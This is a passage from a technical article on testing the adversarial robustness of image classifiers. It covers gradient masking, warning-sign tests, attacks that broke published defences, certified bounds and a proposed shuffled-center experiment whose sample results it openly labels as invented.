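| Detector of adversarial examples | 77% | Incomplete optimisation | 1% |
| JPEG compression | 74% | Transfer failure | 1% |
| Rejection of unusual images | 75% | Incomplete optimisation | 3% |

No indicator triggered on an undefended network or an adversarially trained one. But Pintor and colleagues mostly chose defences with known flaws in their evaluations, so the results don't show how often the indicators would miss unfamiliar flaws. They warn that a network can be weak even if no indicator triggers.

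The last indicator may also raise false alarms. In a further test it triggered on all six published robust networks, and Pintor and colleagues called those evaluations unreliable. APGD without a budget failed to fool one of the six, Carmon's network, on three or four of ten images. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* reports that ordinary PGD without a budget fooled it every time. APGD's failure may therefore come from its settings at extreme budgets, and it isn't good evidence that the network's score at 8/255 is wrong.

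### Tests, warning signs and blind spots

| Test | Warning sign | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| One step against many | FGSM fools more images than PGD, or far fewer | Both attacks may follow the same unsuitable loss |
| Larger budgets | Accuracy rises, levels off or never reaches zero | Accuracy can reach zero eventually and still be inflated at the stated budget |
| More steps and restarts | Accuracy keeps falling | A useless gradient also gives a stable score |
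| SPSA | SPSA fools more images than PGD | It shares PGD's loss and is weak with few random directions |
| Square Attack | It leaves much lower accuracy than gradient-based attacks | It is often too weak to expose masking |
| Transferred images | They fool the defence more often than a white-box attack | They may fail because the two models differ |
| Random search | It breaks images that PGD couldn't | It almost never succeeds on images with thousands of pixel values |
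| AutoAttack | It leaves much lower accuracy than PGD | Its fixed attacks may not suit the defence |
| Gradient norms and zeros | Many entries are exactly zero, or the norm is unusually large | A gradient of normal size can point the wrong way |
| Dividing the logits | Accuracy drops sharply | It detects only masking caused by scale |
| Random vector in place of the gradient | The attack works equally well | It detects only severe masking |
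| Finite differences | Computed and measured slopes disagree | A correct gradient can still be useless |
| Plots of the loss | The surface is jagged, has flat areas or peaks close to the image | The plot may cover too small an area or the wrong directions |
| Continuous measures | Similarity is low or linearisation error is high | Undefended networks have similar values |
| Indicators of attack failure | Any indicator triggers | They cover only known faults and can raise false alarms |

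## When do the standard tests give the wrong answer?

A network can pass several of the standard tests and still be easy to fool. The MMC defence, for example, passed its designers' black-box check but later lost almost all its robust accuracy to a better attack. A badly tuned or faulty attack can also make real robustness look false.

### Two black-box attacks that fail together

In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018) deliberately built a worthless defence that stops two black-box attacks. They were preparing a contest in which networks had to tell birds from bicycles, with a warm-up round that used a fixed set of attacks. Their defence adds Gaussian noise to the image, then outputs exactly 1 for the class with the largest logit and 0 for the other.

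The two attacks failed for different reasons. One used only the predicted label and searched along the decision boundary, but the noise moved the boundary slightly at every query. The other, SPSA, compares the outputs at two nearby points. Because the outputs were always exactly 1 or 0, SPSA had no slope to measure. An attacker could avoid both problems by ignoring the final rounding, averaging over the noise and using the network's ordinary gradients, so an evaluator might wrongly treat the two failed attacks as independent confirmation that the network was robust.

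Researchers still cite passed checks as evidence against masking. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports that its method scores higher than its baselines under AutoAttack and that its lead barely changes as the attack gets stronger. A real gain in robustness would produce these results, but so would masking that slightly weakened all of these attacks.

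### A differentiable network that resists gradient attacks

Masking often has a recognisable cause, such as a rounding step, random choices or very large logits. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa, 2024) reports severe masking without any of these. The researchers placed a small denoising network, called the front end, before an ordinary image classifier. The front end has convolutional layers and a skip connection, which carries the image past those layers and combines it with their output. Every part is differentiable, and designers often add skip connections to help gradients flow.

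Boytsov and colleagues froze the classifier and trained only the front end. They used adversarial training, but for at most one pass through the data and with a learning rate of around one millionth. The trained front end hardly changed the images, so clean accuracy stayed the same. PGD had fooled the unprotected classifiers on almost every image, but it now nearly always failed. The table shows accuracy in per cent with the front end, at a budget of 8/255 for CIFAR and 4/255 for ImageNet:

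| Data set and classifier | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack's gradient attacks | Square Attack | BPDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 91 | 88 | 75 | 1 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10, vision transformer | 97 | 96 | 85 | 1 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100, vision transformer | 84 | 80 | 59 | 3 | 1 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 70 | 68 | 28 | 2 | 0 |
| ImageNet, vision transformer | 82 | 79 | 48 | 21 | 0 |

PGD took 50 steps from each of five starting points, which many evaluators would consider thorough. AutoAttack's gradient attacks included FAB.

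BPDA, the attack in the last column, leaves the front end out when it computes the gradient. Because the front end hardly changes the image, Boytsov and colleagues could use the classifier's own gradient at the original image. Ten steps were enough to fool the networks on nearly every image.

Boytsov and colleagues don't establish how the front end masks the gradient. Tiny ripples like those in the earlier one-pixel example could mask it. Adding 0.001 · sin(5000x) to a pixel value x changes it by at most about a quarter of one brightness level, but makes the slope negative at about 44% of points. BPDA would avoid this by treating the slope as 1.

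Inspecting the gradients would not have revealed the problem. Boytsov and colleagues traced them in networks with a ResNet-152 classifier and found no infinite or undefined values. Only 10% to 30% of the entries were smaller than 0.01, as in a network without the front end. The extreme values were one or two orders of magnitude larger than in that network, but they saw no apparent anomaly.

Two other standard tests did reveal the masking. Square Attack broke most of the single networks. In a plot of accuracy against attack budget, accuracy fell slowly and never reached zero, even when the attacker could set every pixel to any value.

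### How randomness defeats the black-box check

Boytsov and colleagues then combined three such networks into a randomized ensemble, which picks one of its members at random for each prediction and each gradient. The table compares accuracy on CIFAR-10 in per cent, with and without front ends:

| Network | PGD | Square Attack | BPDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet-18 | 0 | 1 | not needed |
| One ResNet-18 with a front end | 88 | 1 | 0 |
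| Three ResNet-18s, chosen at random | 2 | 76 | not needed |
| Three ResNet-18s with front ends, chosen at random | 89 | 74 | 3 |

The front end stops PGD, and the random choice of ensemble member stops Square Attack. Square Attack keeps a change to the input if the loss gets worse, but the loss may have changed only because a different member was used. One of the two attacks still works if only one obstacle is present, but when both are present, the attacks give similar estimates of robust accuracy, between 74% and 89%, when the true figure is at most about 3%.

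AutoAttack doesn't solve this problem. Its version for randomized defences contains only gradient attacks, so it omits the black-box comparison that revealed the single networks' false robustness. Even when Boytsov and colleagues added the black-box Square Attack, the ResNet-18 ensemble with front ends kept 70% accuracy.

The false robustness was even greater when the underlying classifiers had already received some adversarial training. With classifiers trained at a budget of 2/255, the ensemble scored 90.8% under the extended AutoAttack at 8/255, but only 18.2% on adversarial images computed without the front ends. The best CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench scored 71.1% at the time, so a score almost 20 points higher should have raised suspicion by itself.

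### "Ensemble everything everywhere"

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) proposed a defence inspired by human vision. It makes copies of each image at four resolutions, adds random noise, shifts and colour changes to them, and gives the network all the copies at once. Linear classifiers then make separate predictions from several of the network's layers. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had found that an attack on the last layer often leaves the predictions of earlier layers almost unchanged, so they expected a combined prediction to be harder to fool.

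A procedure called CrossMax combines the layers' logits:

1. It subtracts each layer's largest logit from all of that layer's logits, so the layer's top class scores 0.
2. For each class, it subtracts the highest score that any layer gives that class.
3. For each class, it returns the k-th highest of the resulting scores. The released code uses the third highest.

This stops one overconfident layer from deciding the result. It also means that the gradient of each class's score passes through only one or two layers at a time, and these layers can change at every step of an attack. Fort and Lakshminarayanan considered this an advantage because the attacker has to keep adjusting to different layers. But a gradient that keeps switching between layers is also a poor guide to the nearest adversarial example.

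The defence's reported robust accuracies under AutoAttack at 8/255 were about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, without adversarial training. The best adversarially trained networks at the time reached 73.7% and 42.7%. When light adversarial training was added to the defence, its reported accuracies rose to 78% and 51%.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan had two reasons to think these scores were real. First, when they optimised images against the network, the images looked like the target class to a person, as they often do with robust networks. Second, when they replaced the last step of CrossMax with a plain average in one adversarially trained CIFAR-100 network, its accuracy under attack fell from 57.8% to 39.1%. They had expected a larger drop if CrossMax were masking gradients, so they concluded that accidental masking was very unlikely. However, the simpler network still had all the random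 noise, which can also make an attack fail. A better check would have been to test the full defence on adversarial images made against the simpler network.

### Two existing tests that expose the defence

Zhang and colleagues trained the defence with its released code and plotted the loss around an image in two directions, one of them towards an adversarial example. The surface had tall spikes and many local minima where an attack could get stuck. Fixing the random choices made the surface much smoother, but it still had a significant local minimum. Averaging the loss over many random draws also removed most of the roughness, leaving small spikes. The randomness therefore caused most of the spikes, and an attack could average it out.

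The other test checks whether an attack can find an adversarial example that certainly exists. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, plant one as follows:

1. They draw random points well inside the permitted budget around a test image, and others on its edge.
2. They keep the network's features but train a new last layer to put the image and the inner points in one class and the edge points in another.
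3. If this layer separates the two groups perfectly, every edge point is an adversarial example. They run the original attack on the modified network and record whether it finds one.

The test also includes random guesses as a control, because if those succeed nearly as often as the attack, the test is too easy. The attack from the original evaluation of "Ensemble everything everywhere" succeeded in only 60% of cases in this test, so its failure against the real defence was weak evidence of robustness.

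Zimmermann and colleagues tested the original attacks on 13 published defences whose evaluations were all flawed. Eleven of the attacks scored below the pass mark of 95%. One scored 4% because the code let the network's normalisation settings change during the attack. After they fixed this and increased the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75, the attack passed the test every time and reduced the defence's robust accuracy from 60.15% to 1% or less.

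The other two attacks passed the test despite the flaws. In one case, random guesses succeeded more than 75% of the time, so the test was too easy. In the other, the evaluators had aimed the attack away from the predicted label instead of the true one, so it could correct the network's mistake on an image that was already misclassified. The test couldn't detect this because the modified network classifies every clean image correctly. An attack that fails the test is too weak to trust, but one that passes may still be too weak for the real defence, or the evaluator may be using it incorrectly.

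### How an adaptive attack broke it

Zhang and colleagues improved their attack in stages. The table shows the defence's accuracy in per cent at 8/255:

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9 | 64.1 |
| AutoAttack | 61.8 | 47.9 |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0 | 34.6 |
| Images computed with a plain average instead of CrossMax | 32.6 | 22.2 |
| The same, with gradients averaged over random draws | 27.5 | 19.5 |
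| The same, with further tuning and a loss based on logits | 11.3 | 13.8 |

Replacing CrossMax when computing the attack's gradients caused a large drop in accuracy under attack, even though the defence itself still used CrossMax. This shows that CrossMax was masking gradients. The attack used only known techniques.

Adversarial images that make sense to a person are also an unreliable sign of robustness. Some of the images in these tests looked like the class the network predicted, such as a cat with dog-like features, but others did not. The results come from 100 test images per data set, and Zhang and colleagues repeated each attack ten times because of the randomness.

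### When the attack breaks the rules

The first version of that evaluation wrongly reported a robust accuracy near zero. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, traced the error to an attack that ran in up to 20 rounds. Each round limited the change to 8/255, but measured it from the previous round's output instead of the original image. The total change therefore reached about 15.8/255 after two rounds and 30.5/255 after four, and could reach 160/255 after 20. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged the mistake and corrected their results. They now save the final images and use a separate program to measure the changes and run the original defence.

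Fort reports a preliminary robust accuracy of more than 20% on CIFAR-100 under properly limited attacks. That is higher than the corrected 13.8%, but Fort tested a larger network that combined predictions from 54 layers, so the figures don't contradict each other.

Fort also questions whether every successful attack is a failure of the network. At a lecture, Fort showed the audience a short list of classes and an image of a house changed by no more than 8/255. Most people chose "road", as the network had. If a change alters what people see, a robust network shouldn't necessarily keep the original label. But two images and a restricted choice of answers can't show how often this happens.

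### When poor tuning looks like masking

A black-box attack can beat a white-box attack even when the network's gradients are useful. Suppose PGD takes ten steps of 0.1/255 with a budget of 8/255. It can change each pixel by at most 1/255, so a black-box attack that uses the whole budget may easily do better. Larger steps would fix the problem without any change to the network. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) also warns that robustness scores depend heavily on an attack's settings and implementation.

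The usual order on an adversarially trained network gives a useful comparison. Boytsov and colleagues attacked three such networks with standard PGD and with a version that estimates the gradient from the network's outputs. Standard PGD left 42%, 53% and 52% accuracy, while the black-box version left 53%, 62% and 65%. If the order is reversed, an evaluator should first tune the white-box attack:

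- **Step size and number of steps.** The steps must be able to cover the whole budget, and the attack should continue until the loss stops improving. Trying several sizes also shows whether the attack is overshooting.
- **Loss.** A loss based on differences between logits may help, as it did when Mahmood and colleagues attacked their ballot classifiers.
- **Restarts.** The evaluator should try new random starting points and count an image as broken if any run succeeds.

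If the tuned attack does at least as well as the black-box one, and further tuning makes little difference, the original gap came from poor settings. The remaining accuracy may be real, and Räber and colleagues consider this more likely if the attack succeeds at larger budgets.

Tuning the attack can also reveal that a defence was never robust. A defence by Mustafa and colleagues kept 32.3% accuracy under the original PGD attack, 8.2% under PGD with an automatic step size, and 0.7% under FAB. All three attacks use the defence's own gradients, so none had to bypass any part of the network. By contrast, Boytsov and colleagues' front end still kept 75% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attacks with automatic step sizes and different losses. When tuning the attack barely helps but replacing one component breaks the network, that component is probably masking the gradient.

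Randomized ensembles can cause a different false alarm. Boytsov and colleagues adversarially trained three networks with different architectures at 8/255, without front ends. Under PGD, the networks averaged 52% accuracy when attacked one at a time, but an ensemble that chose among them at random kept 64%. AutoAttack, which averages gradients over the random choice, reduced the ensemble's accuracy to 47%. PGD was unsuitable for the ensemble because it followed a different network's gradient from one step to the next. The 17-point gap between the two attacks reflects that problem and is not evidence that the remaining 47% accuracy is false robustness.

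### What a certified bound proves

Certification avoids the question of whether an attack is strong enough. A certified bound is a proof that no change within a stated radius can alter the prediction for a particular image. For an image x with true class y, a verifier has to show that

z_y(x′) − zᵢ(x′) > 0

for every wrong class i and every image x′ within the radius. A valid proof covers all possible attacks, including those that don't use gradients, so gradient masking can't inflate it.

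Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which the verifier finds such a proof. It is a lower bound on robust accuracy, just as an attack gives an upper bound:

certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack

Jung and Szyller (2026) point out in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* that one adversarial example within the certified radius would refute a certificate. Such an example wouldn't refute a claim of 60% robust accuracy, because that claim already allows for failures on 40% of images.

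A network can be much weaker around some images than its average robustness suggests. In one experiment, researchers gave wrong labels to 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images, choosing images close to the decision boundary, and then used adversarial training. At 8/255, PGD restored the original label for 91.1% of the images whose wrong labels the network had learned, but succeeded on only 36.8% of ordinary, correctly classified images. The altered images were meant to be easy targets, so this result doesn't invalidate the ordinary score.

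Certificates are especially simple for classifiers that compare images directly with centers in pixel space. Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers*, start from the distance a between an image and the nearest center of its own class, and the distance b to the nearest center of another class. An attacker has to move the image by at least

(b − a) / 2

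because each unit of movement can increase a by at most one unit and reduce b by at most one. With ordinary ℓ₂ distance, one center per class and a distance D between the two centers, the exact distance to the boundary between them is (b² − a²)/(2D). For a = 3, b = 5 and D = 6, the simple bound is 1 and the exact distance is 1.33.

In most center-based defences, these formulas would limit only how far the features move, not how much the pixels change. Comparing pixels directly avoids this problem, but Voráček and Hein found that it gave uncompetitive results on CIFAR-10.

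### What certification costs

Finding the exact worst case for a neural network is NP-hard (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026, *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*). No known method does it efficiently for every network, and the time exact verifiers need can grow exponentially. Faster verifiers calculate a range that is certain to contain the worst case but may be much too wide.

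Interval bound propagation, for example, starts with the range of values that each pixel can take and calculates the possible range of every unit, layer by layer. Suppose that an input x lies between −1 and 1 and that two units both compute x:

u = x, v = x, margin = u − v + 0.5

The margin is always 0.5, so no attack can succeed. But interval bound propagation doesn't account for u and v always changing together. It combines the lowest u with the highest v and gets a possible margin of −1.5, so it can't certify the network as robust.

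Designers can make certification easier by training a network to keep such ranges narrow, but this often lowers clean accuracy. Adversarially trained networks usually keep more clean accuracy, but proving anything about them is difficult. Recent methods combine the two types of training. Melis and colleagues, for example, train a network to imitate an adversarially trained one on perturbed images, and add a second loss term to keep the certified range narrow.

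For each prediction, randomized smoothing runs the network on many noisy copies of the image, often around a thousand, and uses the votes to calculate a radius within which the prediction can't change. This guarantee holds with high probability but isn't certain.

### The gap between proof and attack

*Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports that accuracy under attack was markedly higher than certified accuracy on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Its method raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 8.5% to 12.5% at an ℓ₂ radius of 2.0. However, it measured the attacks in the ℓ∞ norm, so subtracting certified accuracy from accuracy under attack wouldn't give a valid measure of the gap.

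If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an L2 certificate with a radius of 2.0 covers every L∞ attack at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, because such an attack moves an image by an L2 distance of at most 1.74. The strongest network in Wang's 2026 tests kept 76.4% accuracy under attack at 8/255, about 64 points more than the certified 12.5%.

This is a rough measure of the present gap and probably overstates it. The two scores come from different networks, and the certificate also covers many changes that an attacker limited to 8/255 can't make. Methods that certify ℓ∞ changes directly don't have to cover those extra changes.

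A large gap between accuracy under attack and certified accuracy can occur whether robustness is real or false. The small network with units u and v is completely robust, so no attack succeeds, yet interval bound propagation certifies nothing. The ResNet-18 with a front end keeps 88% accuracy under PGD, so it would show a similar gap if the same verifier certified none of its images, even though BPDA fools it on every image tested. To narrow the gap, an evaluator needs a stronger attack that lowers the upper bound on robust accuracy or a tighter proof that raises the lower bound.

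## How should a defence with shuffled centers be tested?

No published experiment appears to compare the same class centers before and after a permutation and attack the networks thoroughly. Pang and colleagues came closest by testing randomly placed centers, but only with a center norm of 10. A better experiment would change one thing at a time and compare a weak attack with the strongest ones available.

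### Measuring the masking

A simple measure is the masking gap, which is accuracy under PGD with cross-entropy minus accuracy under the worst case of all attacks. Croce and Hein published the figures needed to calculate it for three CIFAR-10 networks. PGD took 100 steps from each of five starting points, at a budget of 8/255:

| Network | PGD, cross-entropy | PGD, CW loss | AutoAttack | Masking gap |
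|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMC loss, clean images only (ResNet-110) | 85.73% | 0.54% | 0.00% | 85.73 |
| MMC loss, adversarial training (ResNet-32) | 56.04% | 44.41% | 43.48% | 12.56 |
| Ordinary adversarial training (Madry) | 44.83% | 45.82% | 44.04% | 0.79 |

If shuffling reduces masking, PGD with cross-entropy should work better, so accuracy under that attack should fall towards worst-case accuracy. Higher accuracy under PGD after shuffling would therefore be evidence against reduced masking, unless worst-case accuracy also rose.

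The second row also shows that adversarial training doesn't remove the gap from a center-based network, so the reference network should be an ordinary adversarially trained one.

### The networks to train

| Arm | Center positions | Assignment | Center norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax training | None | None | None |
| Original centers | One fixed set | Each class gets its own center | 1 and 10 |
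| Shuffled centers | The same set | At least five random permutations | 1 and 10 |
| Random centers | New random points of equal norm | Arbitrary | 1 and 10 |
| Ordinary adversarial training | None | None | None |

The main experiment needs unevenly spaced centers, because a regular simplex is symmetric and shuffling its centers should have no effect. Each class's original center should also be based on its training images. One way is to average the images of each class, subtract the overall average, reduce the result to 64 numbers with a fixed linear projection, and scale every center to the same length. A network could then get closer to its targets just by projecting and amplifying the image, so this is the setup in which shuffling is most likely to help. Each permutation should move every class to a different center.

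Pang and colleagues suggest another suitable arrangement, which they didn't test, for CIFAR-100 and its 20 groups of five related classes. The groups would be at the corners of a large simplex and the classes of each group at the corners of a small one. With norms of 10 and 3, for example, the groups would be 14.5 apart and the classes within a group 4.7 apart. Shuffling would give many classes unrelated neighbours.

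Three comparisons separate the possible causes of a difference:

- **Assignment:** original against shuffled centers, at the same norm.
- **Position:** shuffled against random centers, at the same norm. Comparing random centers with the original ones would change the assignment too.
- **Scale:** norm 1 against norm 10, with the same centers and the same permutation.

In the scale comparison, the squared-distance loss can be 100 times as large at norm 10 as at norm 1, so the same learning rate may not suit both. The experimenter should tune it separately for each norm, on images kept apart from the test set. Dividing the logits of a trained norm-10 network by 100 gives a second comparison without retraining. If the logits are −½‖v(x) − μᵢ‖², this division has the same effect as making the features and centers ten times smaller.

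Even with a norm of 1, cross-entropy isn't an ideal attack loss. In a simplex with ten classes, a feature exactly on its center gives the true class a probability of only 25% and each wrong class about 8%. The gradient no longer vanishes, but it pushes the feature towards all nine wrong classes at once.

With five permutations, the table lists 16 kinds of network. Training each from five random seeds makes 80 networks. A control using a regular simplex, with original and shuffled assignments at both norms, would add 60 more. This is feasible for small networks, since Pernici and colleagues trained 1,500 in five days.

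### The attack sequence

Every network should face the same attacks on the same 1,000 test images, in this order:

1. **Fix the budget.** The attack may change each original pixel value by up to 8/255, before any normalisation. A separate program measures the change in the saved images.
2. **Check for zero gradients.** The evaluator counts exact zeros and records the margins for each class separately, because one class with an isolated center may have no gradient while the others do. As Pintor and colleagues recommend, this check comes before the full attack.
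3. **Run PGD with cross-entropy.** The first run uses the original logits and gives the higher figure in the masking gap. Further runs with divided logits show how much of the gap comes from scale.
4. **Use a scale-invariant loss.** The targeted DLR loss aims at each wrong class in turn.
5. **Move the features towards each wrong center.** The attack needs the permuted list of centers.
6. **Run black-box attacks.** Square Attack is a good choice.
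7. **Transfer images between permutations.** The evaluator tries the images made for one network on the others.

An image counts as robust only if every attack on it fails. Each network should also be tested with the same number of attacks and transferred images, because extra attempts can lower its score but never raise it.

For a wrong class t, the targeted DLR loss in step 4 is

−(z_y − z_t) / (z₍₁₎ − ½(z₍₃₎ + z₍₄₎))

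where z₍₁₎, z₍₃₎ and z₍₄₎ are the largest, third-largest and fourth-largest logits. This loss shouldn't replace cross-entropy entirely. Pintor and colleagues attacked a network that rejects unusual images and gives them nearly equal scores. The denominator of the untargeted DLR loss became tiny, and the attack left 20% accuracy, compared with 2% for cross-entropy.

### Aiming at the centers

The squared distance to a wrong center, the loss with which Tramèr and colleagues broke the MMC defence, is sometimes lower for a failed attack than for a successful one. Suppose an attacker can move a feature vector to either of two points:

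| Point | Distance to the true center | Distance to the wrong center | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 7 | 8 | Could still be correct |
| Q | 10 | 9 | Wrong |

An attack that only reduces the distance to the wrong center prefers P. The evaluator should therefore also try the difference that Pang and colleagues used in their C&W attack, here without the factor of one half:

‖v(x′) − μᵢ‖² − ‖v(x′) − μ_y‖²

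The difference is 15 at P and −19 at Q, so the attack selects Q. The difference is negative exactly when the wrong center is closer than the true one, and the model misclassifies any such point.

If the features of real images stay far from their centers, the attacker can aim for the features of a real image instead. Tramèr and colleagues did this to another defence. They altered the original image until its features matched those of an image from a different class, and the attack succeeded every time. Features from earlier layers may help too. The attack in *LAFEAT* uses them during gradient descent, and it was stronger than the best attacks of its time against many defences.

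### A similar defence with random codes

Tramèr and colleagues also attacked a defence by Verma and Swami that resembles shuffled centers. It gives each class a string of bits and trains a separate network to predict each bit, so every network learns an arbitrary division of the classes into two groups. The defence then chooses the class whose string is closest to the networks' combined output.

The reported accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 57% at a budget of 0.031 and still nearly 40% at 0.5. The high accuracy at 0.5 is a clear sign of masking, although Verma and Swami took the drop in accuracy at large budgets as evidence against masking.

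The cause was numerical. The software applied a sigmoid (which maps a number into the range from 0 to 1), a logarithm, a softmax and another logarithm in succession. Tramèr and colleagues removed the sigmoid and the first logarithm and replaced cross-entropy with a loss based on differences between logits, and accuracy dropped below 20%. They then targeted each of the nine wrong classes from five starting points and counted a success at any step of the attack, which reduced accuracy to below 5%. The arbitrary targets had not made the gradients useful.

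### Tuning and checking the attacks

Simple tuning can matter as much as the loss. Tramèr and colleagues attacked an ensemble of networks with a reported accuracy of 48% at a budget of 0.01. Their changes had a cumulative effect:

| Change to the attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| Step size three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three runs per image | 7% |
| A different attack on the remaining images | 5% |
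| Repeats of that attack | 0% |

The different attack started from a heavily distorted image that the network already misclassified, and moved along the decision boundary towards the original.

Black-box attacks need tuning as well. Doubling Square Attack's queries and using ten restarts lowered the accuracy of Xiao and colleagues' defence from 20.44% to 8.0%, although Croce and Hein ran this version of the attack on only 500 images.

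The transfer test should include images made on the adversarially trained reference network. *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Implicit Neural Representations* (2022) found that transferred images can work better when they come from a robust network. It also tested a defence that permutes the pixels within each 4 × 4 block using a secret key. A white-box attack allowed by the defence's threat model reduced accuracy to 0% at 8/255, although the transfer results could have suggested some robustness.

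Before the main experiment, the evaluator can test the attack code on a case where the correct result is known. The evaluator takes a trained simplex network, permutes its centers and rotates its last layer to match, without retraining. With the same random starting points, every attack should leave the original and the altered copy with the same accuracy, apart from small rounding effects. If the copy looks more robust, the code may still be using the old list of centers. The check is simpler for an ordinary softmax network because, as *On a group of invariances in a class of functions* explains, reordering the rows of the last layer's weights and biases renumbers the classes.

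### How many images are enough?

Suppose a network keeps 50% accuracy on 1,000 images. The standard error, which measures the typical error from testing a random sample of images, is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000) ≈ 0.016

or about 1.6 percentage points. If the evaluator tests two networks on separate samples, the difference between them has a standard error of √2 × 1.58, or about 2.2 points. The two measurements must therefore differ by about 1.96 × 2.2, or 4.4 points, to be significant at the usual 5% level.

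Using the same images for both networks usually gives a more precise comparison, because some images are easy or hard for both. McNemar's test uses only the images on which the networks disagree. *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018) recommends it over a test that treats the two accuracies as independent. If f images survive only on the shuffled network and b survive only on the original one, the difference in accuracy is

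(f − b) / N

where N is the total number of images, as *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) sets out. For example, suppose that f = 65, b = 35 and N = 1,000. The difference is 3 points, with a standard error of about √(65 + 35)/1,000, or 1 point. This is clearly significant, although a 3-point difference between separate samples would not be.

Small samples can also exaggerate an effect. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) gives an example in which two classifiers truly differ by 2 points. With 500 test items, the differences that reached significance would average about 4 points. With 2,000 items, the test would detect the true difference nearly 80% of the time and exaggerate it by only about 10%.

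### Why one training run isn't enough

Testing on more images measures one pair of networks more precisely, but it can't show whether another pair would give the same result. *Noise-Level Adjacency in Diffusion Training* (2026) illustrates this problem, though it shuffled the vectors that encode how much noise an image-generating network's input contains, not class centers. A full shuffle raised the error by about 40% in networks of width 256 and 512, but at width 1024 the increase varied severalfold across five seeds.

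In the shuffling experiment, networks with the same seed should start from the same weights and see the training images in the same order. The evaluator can then calculate one accuracy difference per seed. Suppose that shuffling changes accuracy by +3, −1, +2, 0 and +1 points in five pairs. The average is +1, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about −1 to +3. The first pair alone could have produced the significant result in the McNemar example, but the five pairs together don't establish an effect.

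The evaluator should average the results of the five permutations within each seed before calculating this interval, and also report each permutation's results separately. Five permutations can show a typical effect but may miss unusual ones. If one permutation in ten behaved very differently, five random draws would include no such permutation 59% of the time.

### An invented set of results

The following figures are invented. They show average accuracy in per cent over five seeds, at a budget of 8/255, with the unevenly spaced centers:

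| Network (invented data) | Clean | PGD, cross-entropy | Targeted DLR | Wrong centers | Worst case | Masking gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax | 93 | 0 | 0 | n/a | 0 | 0 |
| Original centers, norm 10 | 92 | 46 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 45 |
| Shuffled centers, norm 10 | 92 | 58 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 57 |
| Random centers, norm 10 | 92 | 44 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 43 |
| Original centers, norm 1 | 92 | 8 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 7 |
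| Shuffled centers, norm 1 | 92 | 8 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| Adversarial training | 84 | 50 | 48 | n/a | 47 | 3 |

If a paper reported only PGD with cross-entropy, shuffling would appear to add 12 points of robustness. If the increase was similar for every seed, it would be statistically significant, but this would show only that this attack failed more often. Other attacks fooled both networks on 99% of images, so shuffling had increased the gradient masking without changing worst-case accuracy.

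Shortening the centers to norm 1 shrinks the gap to 7 points for both assignments, so the scale of the logits causes most of the masking.

These results wouldn't rule out a small change in real robustness. At 1%, worst-case accuracy has almost no room to fall, and a slightly more robust network might still fail on nearly every image at 8/255. The evaluator should repeat the attacks at smaller budgets, such as 1/255 and 2/255, or compare the smallest change to an image that fools each network.

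### Which results would support or refute the argument?

The main comparison is between original and shuffled centers at norm 10:

| Accuracy under PGD with cross-entropy | Worst-case accuracy | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Falls towards the worst case | Unchanged | Less masking, same robustness |
| Falls | Rises | Less masking, more robustness |
| Unchanged | Unchanged | No effect on masking |
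| Rises | Unchanged | More masking, same robustness |
| Rises | Rises equally | Same masking, more robustness |
| Falls | Falls equally | Same masking, less robustness |

The first two patterns would support the claim that shuffling reduces masking, provided they held across seeds and most permutations. There should also be fewer zero gradients, and clean accuracy should stay about the same, because a network that makes more mistakes on clean images has less accuracy to lose under attack. If the logits also shrank, the evaluator should check whether shorter centers close the gap equally well, which would be a simpler remedy.

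The third and fourth patterns would count against the claim. A statistically insignificant difference is not enough to establish the third, because the experiment may have been too small to detect a real effect. The experimenter should decide in advance what reduction in the gap would matter, for example 5 points. A confidence interval from −1 to +3 points would then rule out a reduction that large, but one from −12 to +10 would leave the question open.

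If shuffling appears to matter in the simplex control, the evaluator should check for a coding error, an optimiser that breaks the symmetry, or chance differences between runs before concluding that the effect is real.

### What a paper should publish

Tramèr and colleagues could study the source code of all thirteen defences they attacked, and they released the code for their own attacks. They also offered the defences' designers the code or the adversarial images so that they could check the results. A paper on shuffled centers should publish:

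- the centers, permutations, random seeds and trained weights of every network, including those with poor results
- the training code, with the learning rate for each norm and how the experimenter chose it
- the attack code and all settings, including the attacks that failed
- the final adversarial images in original pixel units, with the program that measures the changes
- the result of every attack on every image, so that others can recalculate the worst case and run paired tests
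- the margins and the share of zero gradients for each class
- separate results for each seed and permutation
- the main comparison and the smallest effect of interest, with evidence that the experimenter chose them before seeing the results
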